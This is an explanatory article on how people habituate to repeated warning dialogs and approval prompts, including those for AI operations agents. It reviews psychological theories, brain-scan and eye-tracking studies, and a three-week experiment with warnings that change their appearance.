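# Habituation to repeated confirmation prompts and warning dialogs

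## Confirmation prompts, security warnings and habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus as that stimulus repeats. Researchers have found it in animals from worms to people, and it is why people who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains. People who see the same dialog box many times look at it less and dismiss it faster. Since the box is usually there to prevent a mistake, habituation can defeat its purpose. Much of the research on this problem concerns security warnings in web browsers and on phones. People now see similar boxes at work when they use AI systems that need approval before acting.

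Suppose an online shop stops taking payments one night. The engineer on call is working with an AI operations agent, a system that diagnoses faults in running software services and proposes or carries out repairs. The agent traces the fault to the shop's web servers and proposes restarting the first one. A box shows the command, with buttons to approve or deny it. The engineer reads the command, checks the server's name and approves. The agent then proposes the same restart for the second server, and for the third, in boxes that differ by a few characters. If the fortieth command names the database that holds the orders, the engineer ought to refuse it, but may by then be paying less attention to the prompts than at the start.

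Agents of this sort are already on the market. Microsoft's *run modes* documentation for its Azure SRE Agent describes a review mode in which the agent proposes an action and a person approves or denies it. Microsoft recommends this mode for production incidents, which are faults in systems customers are using. According to Microsoft's *execute mitigations* page, the agent can run any action an engineer could through Azure's command line.

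A confirmation prompt is a dialog that holds an action until a person agrees to it, like the box that appears before a computer empties its recycle bin. An approval prompt is a confirmation prompt in which a person allows or refuses an action that an AI agent proposes. A security warning tells a person of a possible danger and offers a safer choice, such as leaving a website whose identity the browser cannot verify. Researchers often score security warnings by adherence, the share of warnings at which people take the safer choice. Adherence is a poor measure for approval prompts because neither button is always the safe one. For example, refusing a good repair during an outage prolongs the outage. Adherence also doesn't measure attention, since someone can read a warning closely and still click through it.

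### Why a response fades

Groves and Thompson (1970), in *Habituation*, proposed that a repeated stimulus sets off two separate processes in the nervous system, one that lowers the response and another, sensitization, that raises it. Observed behavior combines the two. Their evidence came from leg reflexes in cats with severed spinal cords and from startle responses to sound in intact rats. Turatto, in *Habituation (of attentional capture) is not what you think it is*, describes the nerve recordings behind this dual-process theory. One type of cell fired less with each repetition, while another fired more at first and declined only later. Each repetition weakens the connections along the pathway from stimulus to response. This weakening accumulates when stimuli come in quick succession and wears off during long gaps. On this theory, forty prompts in an hour should dull the response far more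 than forty in a month.

The Russian physiologist Evgeni Sokolov explained habituation in terms of attention in work published from 1960. He studied the orienting reflex, the involuntary turn of attention toward something new. In his account, the brain builds a model of a stimulus from past encounters and compares each new stimulus with it. A match inhibits the reflex, and the inhibition grows with repeated matches. A mismatch triggers the reflex again. The model also predicts upcoming stimuli, which Turatto illustrates with an experiment of his own. People saw a distracting flash at the same moment in each trial until it captured their attention much less. When the same flash came about a second late, it captured their attention fully.

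The two theories disagree about what causes habituation. If Groves and Thompson are right, the number of stimulations should determine how much the response falls. But Turatto and a colleague held the number of distractors equal and found more habituation when the distractor appeared on a larger share of trials, which is consistent with Sokolov's emphasis on expectation.

A second test is how people respond to an old stimulus after a new one has interrupted the series. The response usually rises, which is called dishabituation. Sokolov attributed this to a disruption of the habituation itself, while dual-process theory attributes it to a general rise in arousal. Steiner and Barry (2014), in *The mechanism of dishabituation*, played 24 students ten identical tones, then one of a different pitch, then the old pitch again. They measured the electrical conductance of the students' skin, which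 jumps when a person orients to something. The responses shrank over the ten tones and grew at the changed tone, and the old tone that followed drew a larger response than the tenth had. The size of this last increase was not significantly correlated with the rise in arousal (correlations of 0.21 and 0.17 in the two conditions). This favors Sokolov's explanation, though a sample of 24 is too small to rule out a modest link. In one condition the students had to count the tones. Counting made the responses larger, but they still declined, which suggests that giving people a reason to pay attention to a warning may not be enough to prevent habituation.

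Security researchers sometimes confuse the two theories. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues attributed Sokolov's idea of comparison with a stored model to dual-process theory. The error hardly affects their predictions, because both theories predict that responses weaken with repetition and that something new produces a stronger response.

A third model, by the psychologist Allan Wagner, is precise enough to calculate with. It treats the mental representation of a stimulus as a large set of elements, each of which is inactive, active or refractory (temporarily unable to be activated again by the stimulus). *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019) reports a simulation in which one showing activates 80 percent of the inactive elements. At each later time step, 10 percent of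 the active elements turn refractory and 2 percent of the refractory ones become inactive again. Recovery is so slow that about half of all the elements are still refractory 32 steps later, and a second showing at that point produces a peak only about half as high as the first. The steps have no fixed length in seconds, so the model predicts the shape of the decline but not how long it takes.

Wagner also held that surroundings come to predict the stimulus, so habituation acquired in one place may not carry over to another. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, give the example of someone who sleeps soundly beside a ticking clock in the bedroom but lies awake when the same clock ticks beside the sofa. The human evidence is limited and mixed. People who had learned to ignore a distractor shown over a picture of countryside were distracted by it again over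 an industrial landscape, but two studies of skin conductance found no effect of changed surroundings. Theory alone is therefore not enough to predict whether an engineer who has stopped reading prompts on quiet weekdays would read them again during an outage.

Hall and Rodríguez more recently proposed that a stimulus loses its force because nothing follows it, an account that Dissegna and colleagues also summarize. Routine approval prompts fit this account fairly well. For example, an engineer approves a prompt, the server restarts, and no harm results.

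### From the first showing to the tenth

The first time the dialog box appears, the engineer has no stored model of it, so they look at it and read it. If the outage has already set off a loud alarm, sensitization may make this response even stronger.

By the second time a prompt appears, the user already has a rough mental model of it, and the layout, colors, buttons and most of the command match that model. Much of the loss of attention seems to happen at this point. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, reports brain scans in which activity in visual areas dropped sharply at only the second exposure to a warning.

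By the tenth showing the decline has probably leveled off, as it did over Steiner and Barry's ten tones. The engineer recognizes the box at a glance and may not look any further. A different server name is now a small change in a box that otherwise looks the same, and it can produce a mismatch only if the engineer happens to look at it.

### The characteristics that matter for dialogs

Researchers agree much more on how habituation behaves than on why it behaves that way. In 2009, Rankin and colleagues revised a list of its characteristics that the field had used since the 1960s, bringing the total to ten. Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues quote the revised list in full. Four patterns in that list are directly relevant to dialogs.

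The response to a repeated stimulus declines, often exponentially, toward a floor that need not be zero. The decline is faster or deeper when the stimulus is more frequent or weaker. The effect of weaker stimuli is an argument against small gray dialog boxes. Repetition can still have an effect after the response reaches its floor, for instance by delaying recovery. An engineer may therefore respond to the fortieth prompt almost as strongly as to the tenth, even though the prompts in between have made the reduced response last longer.

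If the stimulus stops, the response recovers at least in part. But after several rounds of repetition and rest, the response tends to decline faster or further each time, and some of the decline can persist for days or weeks. A night's sleep between incidents should help the engineer, though less so after a month of incidents.

Habituation also generalizes, meaning that it spreads to stimuli that resemble the repeated one. How far it spreads depends on how similar the stimuli seem to the person, which nobody can tell from the design. In studies that Turatto reviews, a new color was enough to make an ignored distractor capture attention again, but with suitable training, people's habituation carried over to distractors they had not seen before. Generalization is a concern for approval prompts because an agent's dangerous proposals appear in the same dialog box as its harmless ones.

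The last pattern is the renewed response to a changed stimulus, as in the jump at Steiner and Barry's eleventh tone. It is the opposite end of the scale from generalization, because attention returns when habituation does not carry over to the new stimulus. Designers rely on this when they vary the look of a warning, as do experimenters who need to show that a decline in response is habituation.

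### Other reasons for clicking through

An engineer who approves the fortieth command without reading it may be habituated, but the click alone does not prove it. People most easily confuse habituation with habit, partly because the words sound alike. Vance and colleagues treat habit as a matter of behavior, in which a cue automatically triggers a sequence of acts that a person learned because it served some earlier goal. Habituation concerns attention and requires no act. Vance and colleagues also call habituation non-associative, unlike habit, though Wagner's work on surroundings blurs that distinction. Swapping the two buttons while recording eye movements would help to separate habit from habituation. A person acting from habit may look straight at the box and still click where "approve" used to be. A habituated person spends less time looking at the box each time it appears, whichever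 button they then press.

Tiredness also lowers attention, and rest relieves both tiredness and habituation, so an engineer who is sharp again in the morning could have been suffering from either. Changing the prompt is a more informative test, because Steiner and Barry distinguish habituation from fatigue by whether a changed stimulus interrupts the decline in response. A tired engineer should read a redesigned box about as badly as the old one, and should also be slow with log files and phone calls. However, the changed tone in their experiment also raised arousal, so a novel box might briefly wake a tired person up. Comparing engineers who have worked equally long shifts but seen different numbers of prompts would avoid this problem.

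Someone who does not know what a command does will misjudge it even at the first prompt. Asking them to explain the command will reveal the misunderstanding. Clearer wording should help them, but a new background color should not.

A reasoned decision to ignore prompts is the hardest explanation to distinguish from habituation, because it can also become more common with repetition. Thirty-nine harmless restarts are evidence that the fortieth will be harmless. Microsoft in fact advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then let it act alone on patterns they consistently approve. A weakness in that advice is that a log of approvals looks the same whether or not anyone read the prompts. Two manipulations would distinguish the two explanations. Telling engineers that the agent has begun to make mistakes, without changing the dialog, should slow down those who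 were relying on its record. Changing the dialog while the agent stays equally reliable should restore attention lost to habituation, but give engineers who were relying on the agent's record no new reason to read.

Few early studies of security warnings made checks of this kind. Of the eleven that Vance and colleagues list, seven only inferred habituation from what people did or said. For example, Sotirakopoulos and colleagues (2011) found poor adherence to every browser warning they tried and attributed it to habituation, but warnings that nobody understood would have produced the same result. In a study by Krol and colleagues (2012), 81 percent of participants ignored a download warning, and 56 percent of those later said they did so because they saw warnings every day. But habituation happens without awareness, so people cannot reliably report it, and their answer fits a reasoned decision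 at least as well.

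## What brain scans and eye tracking show as a warning repeats

People cannot reliably report their own habituation, so researchers have looked for signs of it in brain activity, eye movements and hand movements. A group based mainly at Brigham Young University in Utah has used all three to study security warnings. These are indirect measures of attention, which usually change along with it but can also change for other reasons.

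### Three stand-ins for attention

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen levels in different parts of the brain. Active nerve cells draw in fresh blood, so a change in oxygen suggests a change in nearby activity. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) describe dividing the brain into cubes about three millimeters wide and searching for those whose signal changes as a warning repeats. They were looking for repetition suppression, the drop in brain activity when a person sees the same image again. The signal from a single viewing is noisy, so an experiment needs many viewings, much closer together than warnings appear in daily life.

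An eye tracker films the eye and works out where it is pointing. Eyes move in jumps and take in detail during the pauses between them, called fixations. People make fewer fixations on a picture they have seen before, sometimes even when they don't remember seeing it. A drop in fixations can therefore reveal a memory the person could not have reported, but it doesn't show whether they understood what they looked at.

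The cheapest method is to record the mouse cursor's position every few milliseconds, which gives its path and speed. Fox School of Business (2017), summarizing a talk by the neuroscientist Brock Kirwan, describes an experiment in which people installed Chrome extensions, some of which asked for mild permissions and others for alarming ones. The researchers took a straight path to the "Agree" button as a sign of inattention, and a path that wandered around the page as a sign of reading. This method works on people's own computers, but it is the least direct of the three, because people move the mouse faster with practice and a careful reader may not move it until they are ready to click.

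### The steepest fall comes early

The 2015 study by Anderson and colleagues, described in Packet Storm's *MRIs show our brains shutting down when we see security prompts* (2015), used brain scans in one experiment and mouse tracking in another. In the first, 25 people each viewed 560 images in a scanner. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply at the second showing and kept falling, with a large overall decline after 13 repeats. The headline overstates this result, since the response weakened but did not shut down. The early drop fits the roughly exponential decline that researchers find with other repeated stimuli. In the second experiment, software recorded people's mouse movements as they used a laptop. In both experiments, attention to polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance between showings, declined more slowly than attention to ordinary ones.

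In *fighting designs in habituation since 1883*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Böck (2015) complained that the brain-scan study had a small sample and that the researchers had probably not registered their plans in advance. He also doubted that anyone had replicated the result. He wrote that studies that find something by scanning a few people's brains are common and often mean little. The researchers have since reported the same kind of decline in other scanning experiments and put the data and analysis scripts for one of them online. That answers part of the complaint, but a replication by a different laboratory would be more convincing.

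### From twelve designs to four

The polymorphic warnings began as twelve variations, which the group drew from earlier research on warnings of all kinds. One variation altered the border, for example, and another the signal word (a word such as "Danger" that announces a hazard). The content of the warning stayed the same. The researchers compared the variations in the scanner and kept the four that held attention best:

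- a symbol, such as an exclamation point
- a red background
- a jiggle as the warning appears
- a zoom that makes the warning grow

Choosing the best four of twelve designs in this way overstates how well they work, because some will have scored well by luck, so a fair test needs new measurements. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016) tested the four in a more realistic setting, with 80 people on their own computers, and the mouse data again indicated less habituation than with conventional warnings. *Your Memory is Working Against You* (Anderson, Jenkins and colleagues, 2016) found a similar advantage with an eye tracker in a single session. Luck in the original selection therefore probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. However, these experiments tested the variations as a set, so we can't tell from them whether the symbol matters more than the jiggle.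 An animation might also delay people's mouse movements for a moment without making them read the warning.

*Perceptual specificity in visual object priming*, an older fMRI study, suggests why appearance matters. People judged the size of pictured objects. Some pictures were exact repeats, some showed a different example of an earlier object, such as a second umbrella, and some showed new objects. Many brain regions were less active for repeated objects than for new ones, and in several of them activity fell more for exact repeats than for different examples. If warnings work the same way, a red background should preserve only part of the response, because the person still recognizes the dialog as a warning.

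### Five days in the scanner

An advantage that lasts for one session might disappear by midweek, once people have seen all four variations. Vance and colleagues tested this by scanning 15 people aged 19 to 29 at the same hour on five consecutive days.

Each person saw 40 different warnings from browsers, antivirus programs and similar software. Each warning appeared four times a day, for 160 showings. Twenty warnings always looked the same, and the other twenty appeared once a day in each of the four variations. The researchers mixed in 80 showings of ordinary software screenshots that also repeated, plus 20 screenshots that were new that day, for a total of 260 images a day. Each image stayed up for three seconds, and participants pressed a button to rate how severe its content was.

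The new screenshots were a check on tiredness, which, unlike habituation, should weaken the response to new images as well.

| Day | Mean fixations | Mean time fixating (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 2.35 |
| 2 | 8.08 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 8.09 | 2.14 |
| 4 | 7.71 | 2.11 |
| 5 | 7.35 | 2.08 |

The number of fixations fell by about 19 percent over the week, and more than half of that fall came between the first day and the second. On the last day, people's eyes still rested on the image for about two of the three seconds, with fewer and slightly longer fixations.

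Within a day, people made about 0.25 fewer fixations on a warning each time it reappeared, a drop of roughly 0.75 between the first showing and the fourth. Overnight, they regained 0.37 of a fixation on average, about half of the day's loss, and the decline then continued from that level.

Whether recovery shrinks over the week is less certain. The scans showed significant recovery on days two to four but not on day five. With only 15 people, though, a non-significant result on one day is weak evidence, and a direct test found no trend in the scans. Vance and colleagues report that recovery in fixation counts shrank significantly, but their statistic (a chi-squared of 2.64 with one degree of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10 in an ordinary test, not the value below 0.05 that they state. The time people spent fixating gives clearer support for shrinking recovery.

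The timing of the decline also differed between parts of the brain. Activity in visual areas and parts of the frontal lobes fell within each session, then recovered overnight in much the same areas. The steady decline from day to day appeared in the insula, which other researchers have linked to arousal and to the anticipation of bad events. Perhaps people look at a warning attentively again each morning, while the alarm it causes keeps fading. That is a guess, because the insula also becomes active in many other situations.

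The polymorphic warnings kept an advantage all week, though a smaller one than readers might expect from the group's word "substantially". Within a day, people made 0.31 fewer fixations with each showing of an unchanging warning and 0.20 fewer with each showing of a changing one. Across all twenty showings in the week, the declines were 0.115 and 0.091 per showing, so changing the appearance slowed the decline by about a fifth. Vance and colleagues also predicted that responses to changing warnings would recover more overnight, because people would form a less stable memory of them and forget it sooner. Neither the scans nor the eye tracking supported this.

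People can't fixate on a box while it jiggles or grows, and the changing warnings started with about 0.8 fewer fixations than the others. The researchers adjusted for this by comparing only rates of decline. But a response that starts lower has less room to fall, which could account for some of the changing warnings' advantage.

The scans avoid this difficulty but have other problems. A scan covers thousands of cubes, and some of them will show almost any pattern by chance. The group accepted a cluster if it had at least 40 neighboring cubes that each passed a threshold of p < 0.02, which is lenient. They then measured the effects in the same data they had used to pick the clusters, which tends to exaggerate the effects. They justified the small sample with a pilot study in which repetition had such a large effect that four people would have been enough to detect it, but the difference between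 changing and unchanging warnings is much smaller and takes more people to detect.

The researchers could also have made more use of the new screenshots, which seem to be missing from their fixation analysis. The analysis covers 11,976 viewings, almost exactly the number of warnings that 15 people saw in five days (12,000). Without the new screenshots for comparison, boredom with the scanner could explain part of the fall from 9.1 fixations to 7.35. Boredom cannot easily explain why fixations fell more slowly for changing warnings than for unchanging ones, since both kinds appeared in random order in the same sessions.

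### Warnings and ordinary screenshots

*Users Aren’t (Necessarily) Lazy* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2014) reports an early experiment by the same group. Activity in visual areas of the brain fell as people repeatedly saw images of warnings and spreadsheets, and it fell more sharply for warnings. One might expect the opposite, since warnings are supposed to be more alarming.

*Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) compared security warnings with screenshots of programs such as Word and Excel in 22 people aged 20 to 27, 18 of them men. Participants saw twenty warnings and twenty program screenshots six times each, in random order, mixed with twenty other screenshots that appeared only once. For each image, they pressed a button to indicate whether it was common or uncommon in their experience.

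Repetition changed activity in fifteen brain areas. Activity fell in thirteen of them and was still falling at the sixth showing, so the experiment does not show where the decline levels off. With one exception, the new screenshots produced more activity in every area than the last showing of the repeated images, so general tiredness is a poor explanation for the decline. The exception was in the right insula, where the new screenshots did not produce more activity than the repeated warnings. This is unsurprising because that region responded more strongly to warnings than to screenshots in general.

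The right insula was one of three regions, all toward the front of the brain, where warnings produced more activity than screenshots. Yet repetition suppression there was similar for both. Warnings may produce a stronger response at first, but this experiment provides no evidence that the response lasts longer.

In some visual areas, activity fell faster in response to the screenshots than to the warnings, contrary to the 2014 result. The screenshots were about twice as wide and twice as tall as the warnings, and they contained more detail. Kirwan and colleagues adjusted for size but not for detail, so activity may have fallen faster for the screenshots because it started higher. The two experiments don't settle whether people habituate faster to warnings or to ordinary software. Either way, people still habituate to warnings that look serious.

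Activity rose with repetition in the remaining two areas, the precuneus and the posterior cingulate cortex. Both belong to the default mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people are less engaged in a task. Kirwan and colleagues searched the brain for other areas with the same pattern as the precuneus and found several more in this network. They concluded that people's minds were probably wandering as the images repeated.

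That is plausible, but the researchers did not ask participants what they were thinking about, and participants kept responding to more than 94 percent of the images. Activity in some brain regions also rises when a person recognizes something familiar. Deciding whether an image is common may well involve searching memory, so part of the rise could come from remembering.

### Why a repeated image produces less activity

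Neuroscientists disagree about the cause of repetition suppression. One explanation is neural fatigue, in which cells that have just fired need time before they can respond fully again. The other is that higher areas of the brain predict what the eyes are about to see, and an image that matches the prediction causes less activity. The dispute resembles the older one between dual-process theory and Sokolov's stored model.

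The evidence that Kirwan and colleagues summarize is divided. Summerfield and colleagues (2008) found that suppression depended on how often people expected images to repeat, as the prediction account requires. Larsson and Smith (2012) found that expectation mattered only when people paid attention to the image. Kovács and colleagues (2013) found that the probability of repetition had no effect when the images were objects. Vance and colleagues, however, cite cases in which suppression lasted for days, and it is hard to see how cells could need that long to recover from firing. Valentini (2011) concluded in a review that both processes contribute.

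For dialogs, the two causes call for different remedies. If cells need rest, longer gaps between prompts should help. If prediction is the main cause, a prompt that looks unexpected or appears at an unexpected time should restore some of the response even without a gap, while a long run of identical prompts will make the next one especially easy to predict. In the five-day experiment, a night's rest and a changing appearance both helped. This fits Valentini's conclusion but does not show how much each process contributes.

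### Inattention or efficient recognition

In the 2015 paper, which Packet Storm quotes, the researchers argue from their scans that habituation is "largely obligatory" and that training users to be more vigilant is incomplete on its own. Bitdefender's press article *MRIs Prove Security Warnings Push Our Brains' Pause Buttons* went further, attributing users' failure to heed warnings more to biology than to "willful ignorance".

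A brain scan alone cannot show whether effort can prevent the decline, because something in the brain will change whatever people do with a warning, including deliberately skipping it. To find out, researchers would have to give some participants a good reason to keep reading, such as a payment, and compare them with the rest. The scanning experiments described here had no such group. Steiner and Barry's tone-counting condition comes closer to this test, but counting tones is very different from judging whether a command is dangerous.

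Less activity may also mean that the brain is doing the same job with less effort. People process something more easily when they have encountered it before, an effect psychologists call priming. For example, they need only a few glances to recognize a friend's face. By the fourth showing, an unchanged warning in the scanner contained nothing new, so a participant who looked at it less missed nothing. In the five-day experiment, people still rated 99.8 percent of the images, and on average they rated the warnings as more severe than the ordinary software.

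Recognizing a warning quickly becomes dangerous when it looks familiar but its content has changed, as when the usual approval prompt names a different server. Researchers could test this by changing a few important words in a warning that people had already seen many times and checking whether they noticed. The scanning experiments varied how a warning looked, and in one variation its signal word, but kept its message the same. They therefore show that people look less at warnings they already know, but don't show which changes in the message people would miss.

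The setting also differed from ordinary computer use. Participants lay on their backs in a noisy machine and rated pictures of warnings. They had no work to get back to and nothing to lose by a bad choice. Vance and colleagues argue that the crowded schedule made the test of polymorphic warnings harder, and that a design that works despite hundreds of images a day should work even better when warnings are rare. That does not follow, because there is less habituation to prevent when warnings are rare, so changing their appearance could help less.

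Kirwan and colleagues did not ask participants how familiar they already were with the warning images, and anyone who has used Windows for years has probably seen similar ones. The first showing in the scanner was therefore not a true first encounter, and the response to a completely unfamiliar warning may drop more than these experiments suggest. Years of unrelated notifications may also have dulled the response, a possibility that *The Fog of Warnings* investigates.

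Vance and colleagues acknowledge that people can pay less attention to a warning and still respond safely, because they recognize it and have already decided what to do. They therefore followed the scans with a three-week experiment on people's own phones, recording whether participants accepted or rejected risky apps.

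## Warnings that change their appearance, tested over three weeks

Vance and colleagues used permission warnings in their phone experiment. These warnings appear before a person installs an app and list what it will be able to do on the phone. Participants saw only a few warnings a day for 15 weekdays. The experiment is the main evidence that changing a warning's appearance affects what people do as well as where they look.

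### The staged app store

The researchers built an app store that ran in a phone's web browser. They told the participants, students at an American university, that the store was unconnected to the research team and that the study was about how people rank apps. Each weekday the store offered ten little-known apps from one category, such as travel or finance. Participants had to install three on their own Android phones, rank them and report the ranking in a separate survey. Keeping the survey separate made it believable that the store might contain dangerous apps, but the researchers controlled the apps and had checked that they were safe.

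When a participant tapped the download button, a warning listed the permissions the app supposedly wanted. Thirteen of the possible permissions were harmless, such as setting an alarm or changing the wallpaper. Participants had instructions to reject any app that asked for one of four others:

- charging purchases to their credit card
- deleting their photos
- recording from the microphone at any time
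- selling their web-browsing data

Participants had to pass a quiz on these four forbidden permissions before they could start, and the instructions warned that reviewing too many apps with them might cost participants their course credit. Anyone who accepted a forbidden permission was breaking a rule they had known at the start. Participants apparently still knew the rule at the end, when they rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.03 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.97 for the harmless ones.

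At least one of the first three apps a participant chose each day requested a forbidden permission, and each later app had a 50 percent chance of doing so. Refusing risky apps therefore took more time. On an average day, a student who refused all of them would have needed five or more downloads to find three acceptable apps, while a student who accepted everything needed only three.

One group of students saw the same warning design throughout, while a second group saw a design that changed each time. The researchers made sixteen variations, half of them animated. The animations that Vance and colleagues illustrate include warnings that flip, swing, pulse or stretch like a rubber band. Each student in the second group saw four variations for four days and then moved on to another four. Because of the four-day cycle, new sets did not always start on a Monday, so the researchers could distinguish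 the effect of a new set from that of a weekend's rest. If the sets did not overlap, the sixteen variations were enough for sixteen days, and the experiment ended before anyone had to see an old set again.

The listed permissions differed from app to app in both groups, so the fixed warning looked the same each time but its content changed. The brain scans left this case open, and it is the one that resembles an approval prompt.

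Of 134 students who signed up, 32 dropped out in the first half. The analysis covers the other 102, of whom 55 saw fixed warnings and 47 saw polymorphic ones. They saw 7,248 warnings in total, about 71 per student, or an average of 4.74 per student each weekday. Of these, 2,695 contained a forbidden permission.

### How adherence fell

Both groups of students began by refusing 87 percent of the risky apps. After three weeks, those with fixed warnings refused 55 percent, and those whose warnings changed appearance refused 76 percent. Varying the appearance prevented about two-thirds of the decline.

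Vance and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 2,695 risky warnings. It predicts the log-odds of adherence, which is the natural logarithm of the chance that a student refuses the app divided by the chance that they accept it. If *n* is the number of warnings the student has seen so far, harmless ones included, the fitted log-odds *L* are:

- fixed warnings: *L* = 2.082 − 0.027*n*
- polymorphic warnings: *L* = 2.320 − 0.012*n*

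The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*L*)) converts the log-odds, *L*, into a probability. After 71 fixed warnings, *L* is 2.082 − 1.917 = 0.165, which gives a student a 54 percent chance of refusing the next risky app. After 71 polymorphic warnings, *L* is 2.320 − 0.852 = 1.468, and the chance is 81 percent.

| Warnings seen | Predicted adherence, fixed | Predicted adherence, polymorphic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 91% |
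| 20 | 82% | 89% |
| 40 | 73% | 86% |
| 71 | 54% | 81% |

The prediction for fixed warnings is close to the observed 55 percent. The prediction for polymorphic warnings is five points above the observed 76 percent, probably because the formula describes a typical student, while the observed figure averages all students, including some who accepted almost anything. Adjusting for the variation between students implied by the model's fit statistics lowers the prediction to about 77 percent.

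Each additional fixed warning lowered the odds of a refusal by about 2.7 percent, and each additional polymorphic warning by about 1.2 percent. If these trends continued beyond the experiment, adherence would fall to 50 percent after about 77 fixed warnings or 193 polymorphic ones. At the students' rate of exposure, that would take a little over three weeks for fixed warnings and about eight weeks for polymorphic ones. This extrapolation is risky because habituation usually levels off and the supply of new designs would have run out. But it fits the view in *SoK* (2022), a review of phishing research, that polymorphic warnings slow habituation but eventually lose their effectiveness.

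The formulas above leave out the effect of breaks. The model adds 0.787 to the log-odds when a risky warning comes after a break of a day or more, which multiplies the odds of a refusal by about 2.2. For the student who has seen 71 fixed warnings, this raises the chance of refusing from 54 to 72 percent. A break offsets the effect of about 29 fixed warnings, but only for the next warning.

This estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of 0.414, so the data are compatible with anything from no recovery to a nearly fivefold increase in the odds. Impatience could also produce the same pattern, because students who have just opened the store can easily pick another app, but after two or three refusals they may want to finish. In the model, students showed no sign of recovering more from polymorphic warnings than from fixed ones, which agrees with the scans.

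### How strong the evidence is

Because students were randomly assigned to the two groups, the 21-point gap at the end is easier to interpret than the fall within either group. Students in both groups could get bored with the same daily task, and could learn that nothing bad happened when they installed a forbidden app. Vance and colleagues call this learning the "crying wolf" effect and accept that it may have played a part. It could explain the whole 11-point fall in the polymorphic group and some of the fall in the other. But it does not easily explain the gap between them, because changing a warning's appearance gives people no better reason to believe the danger is real. The experiment therefore separates habituation from a reasoned decision to ignore warnings better than most earlier studies did.

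The gap may have other explanations. Everyone in the polymorphic group said afterwards that they had noticed the changes. Some may have guessed that the researchers were interested in the warnings and so behaved more carefully. The flashing and swinging designs may also have held attention because they were striking, whether or not they varied. A third group that saw one striking design for the whole three weeks would have tested this.

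Another problem is that adherence covers only the risky apps, and Vance and colleagues do not report how often each group refused harmless ones. If the changing designs made students warier of every app, the polymorphic group would have refused more risky apps without reading the warnings any more carefully. Unnecessary refusals do little harm in an app store with plenty of alternatives, but they would do much more during an outage.

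The p-values are one-tailed, so they count only differences in the direction the researchers predicted and are half the two-tailed values. In a two-tailed test, the slower decline with polymorphic warnings is still significant (p of about 0.003), but the recovery result is not, because its p-value rises from just under 0.03 to about 0.057. The model also seems to allow each student a different starting level but not a different rate of decline. If some students tire of warnings much faster than others, the true uncertainty is larger than the model indicates. Even if the standard errors are accurate, changing the design may have slowed the decline by as little as a fifth or as much as nine-tenths.

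Nearly a quarter of the students dropped out, and Vance and colleagues don't say how many came from each group. If the animations irritated people into leaving, those who stayed in the polymorphic group would be unusually patient or conscientious. The final group sizes of 55 and 47 could reflect this or chance.

The participants had an average age of 22 and were completing an assignment for course credit and up to $40. The forbidden permissions were also far more blatant than any Android displays. An engineer glancing at a command could miss one changed server name more easily than a student glancing at a list would miss an item about selling their browsing data, so the students' 76 percent may be too high an estimate for approval prompts.

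In the model, the number of warnings, the design and the rest periods together explained about 10 percent of the variation, and stable differences between students explained roughly another 25 percent. Some students kept refusing risky apps whichever design they saw.

The evidence that changing a warning's appearance alone helps depends heavily on one research group, which carried out the phone experiment, the brain scans, and the eye-tracking and mouse-tracking studies. An independent experiment from 2007 also reported a benefit from polymorphic dialogs, but those dialogs varied the input a person had to give.

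### Objections to changing the design

Designers normally try to keep an interface consistent so that people can use what they have already learned. In *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings*, Korka, Salehzadeh Niksirat and Cherubini (2023) review evidence for and against consistency. They repeat warnings researcher Michael Wogalter's long-standing advice to change a warning's appearance to reduce habituation. But they also describe a study in which a standard table, modeled on nutrition labels, helped people compare privacy policies. In another study, people became habituated to a privacy assistant's prompts, but the familiarity also made them more confident in using it. A fixed appearance also helps security, because people who know what the real warning looks like are more likely to spot a forgery.

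One answer is to vary only the color, the border or the way the box appears, and keep the wording and buttons in place so that people could still find the command and the "deny" button where they expect them. It is unclear whether this would keep the whole benefit, because Vance and colleagues reported only combined results for the sixteen variations.

Changing warnings may also annoy people. Campus Technology's *Research* (2018), a news report on the study, says the researchers wanted variations that make people "pay attention without being annoyed". The experiment ran for three weeks partly to see whether people would come to dislike the novelty. Adherence stayed higher in the polymorphic group, which is reassuring, but people can obey a warning that irritates them. The students also saw only about five warnings a day. An engineer who gets forty prompts in an hour might find a swinging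 box intolerable, and would lose a moment to each animation. In the same report, Vance advises designers to limit the number of warnings first, then add visual novelty.

A more basic objection is that random changes are unrelated to risk. In the phone experiment, a flashing warning was no more likely than a plain one to contain a forbidden permission. People who see enough flashing warnings about harmless apps could learn that flashing does not indicate risk.

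*APOLLO* (Desolda, Greco and Viganò, 2024) describes a tool that uses a language model to detect phishing emails and explain what is suspicious about each one, such as a link that doesn't lead where its label indicates. The explanation changes with the threat, so the warnings vary in an informative way. Desolda and colleagues argue that this should reduce habituation, but their study with 20 people measured how understandable and trustworthy the explanations seemed, not whether people habituated to them.

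Cau, Desolda and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?*, compared explanations of this kind written by two language models with handwritten ones in an experiment with 750 people. The models' explanations protected people about as well, so an expert no longer needs to write them. Explanations that pointed out suspicious features worked better on real phishing emails, while explanations of what would have made the email look safe were better at reducing false alarms. The experiment was not designed to test whether people still pay attention to either kind after many repetitions.

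The phone experiment gives a reason to doubt that new text is enough. The fixed warnings also listed different permissions depending on the risk, yet adherence fell to 55 percent. Better text won't help people who no longer look closely at the warning. A full explanation may hold attention longer than a list of permissions, but someone would have to test that over several weeks.

Designers could instead tie the appearance to the risk, so that the box looks different only when an action is unusual or dangerous. *The Fog of Warnings* supports part of this idea with evidence that warnings resist habituation better when they don't look or work like routine notifications. But software must first identify the dangerous actions. If it misses one, the ordinary-looking box could make people less careful than they would have been without the scheme.

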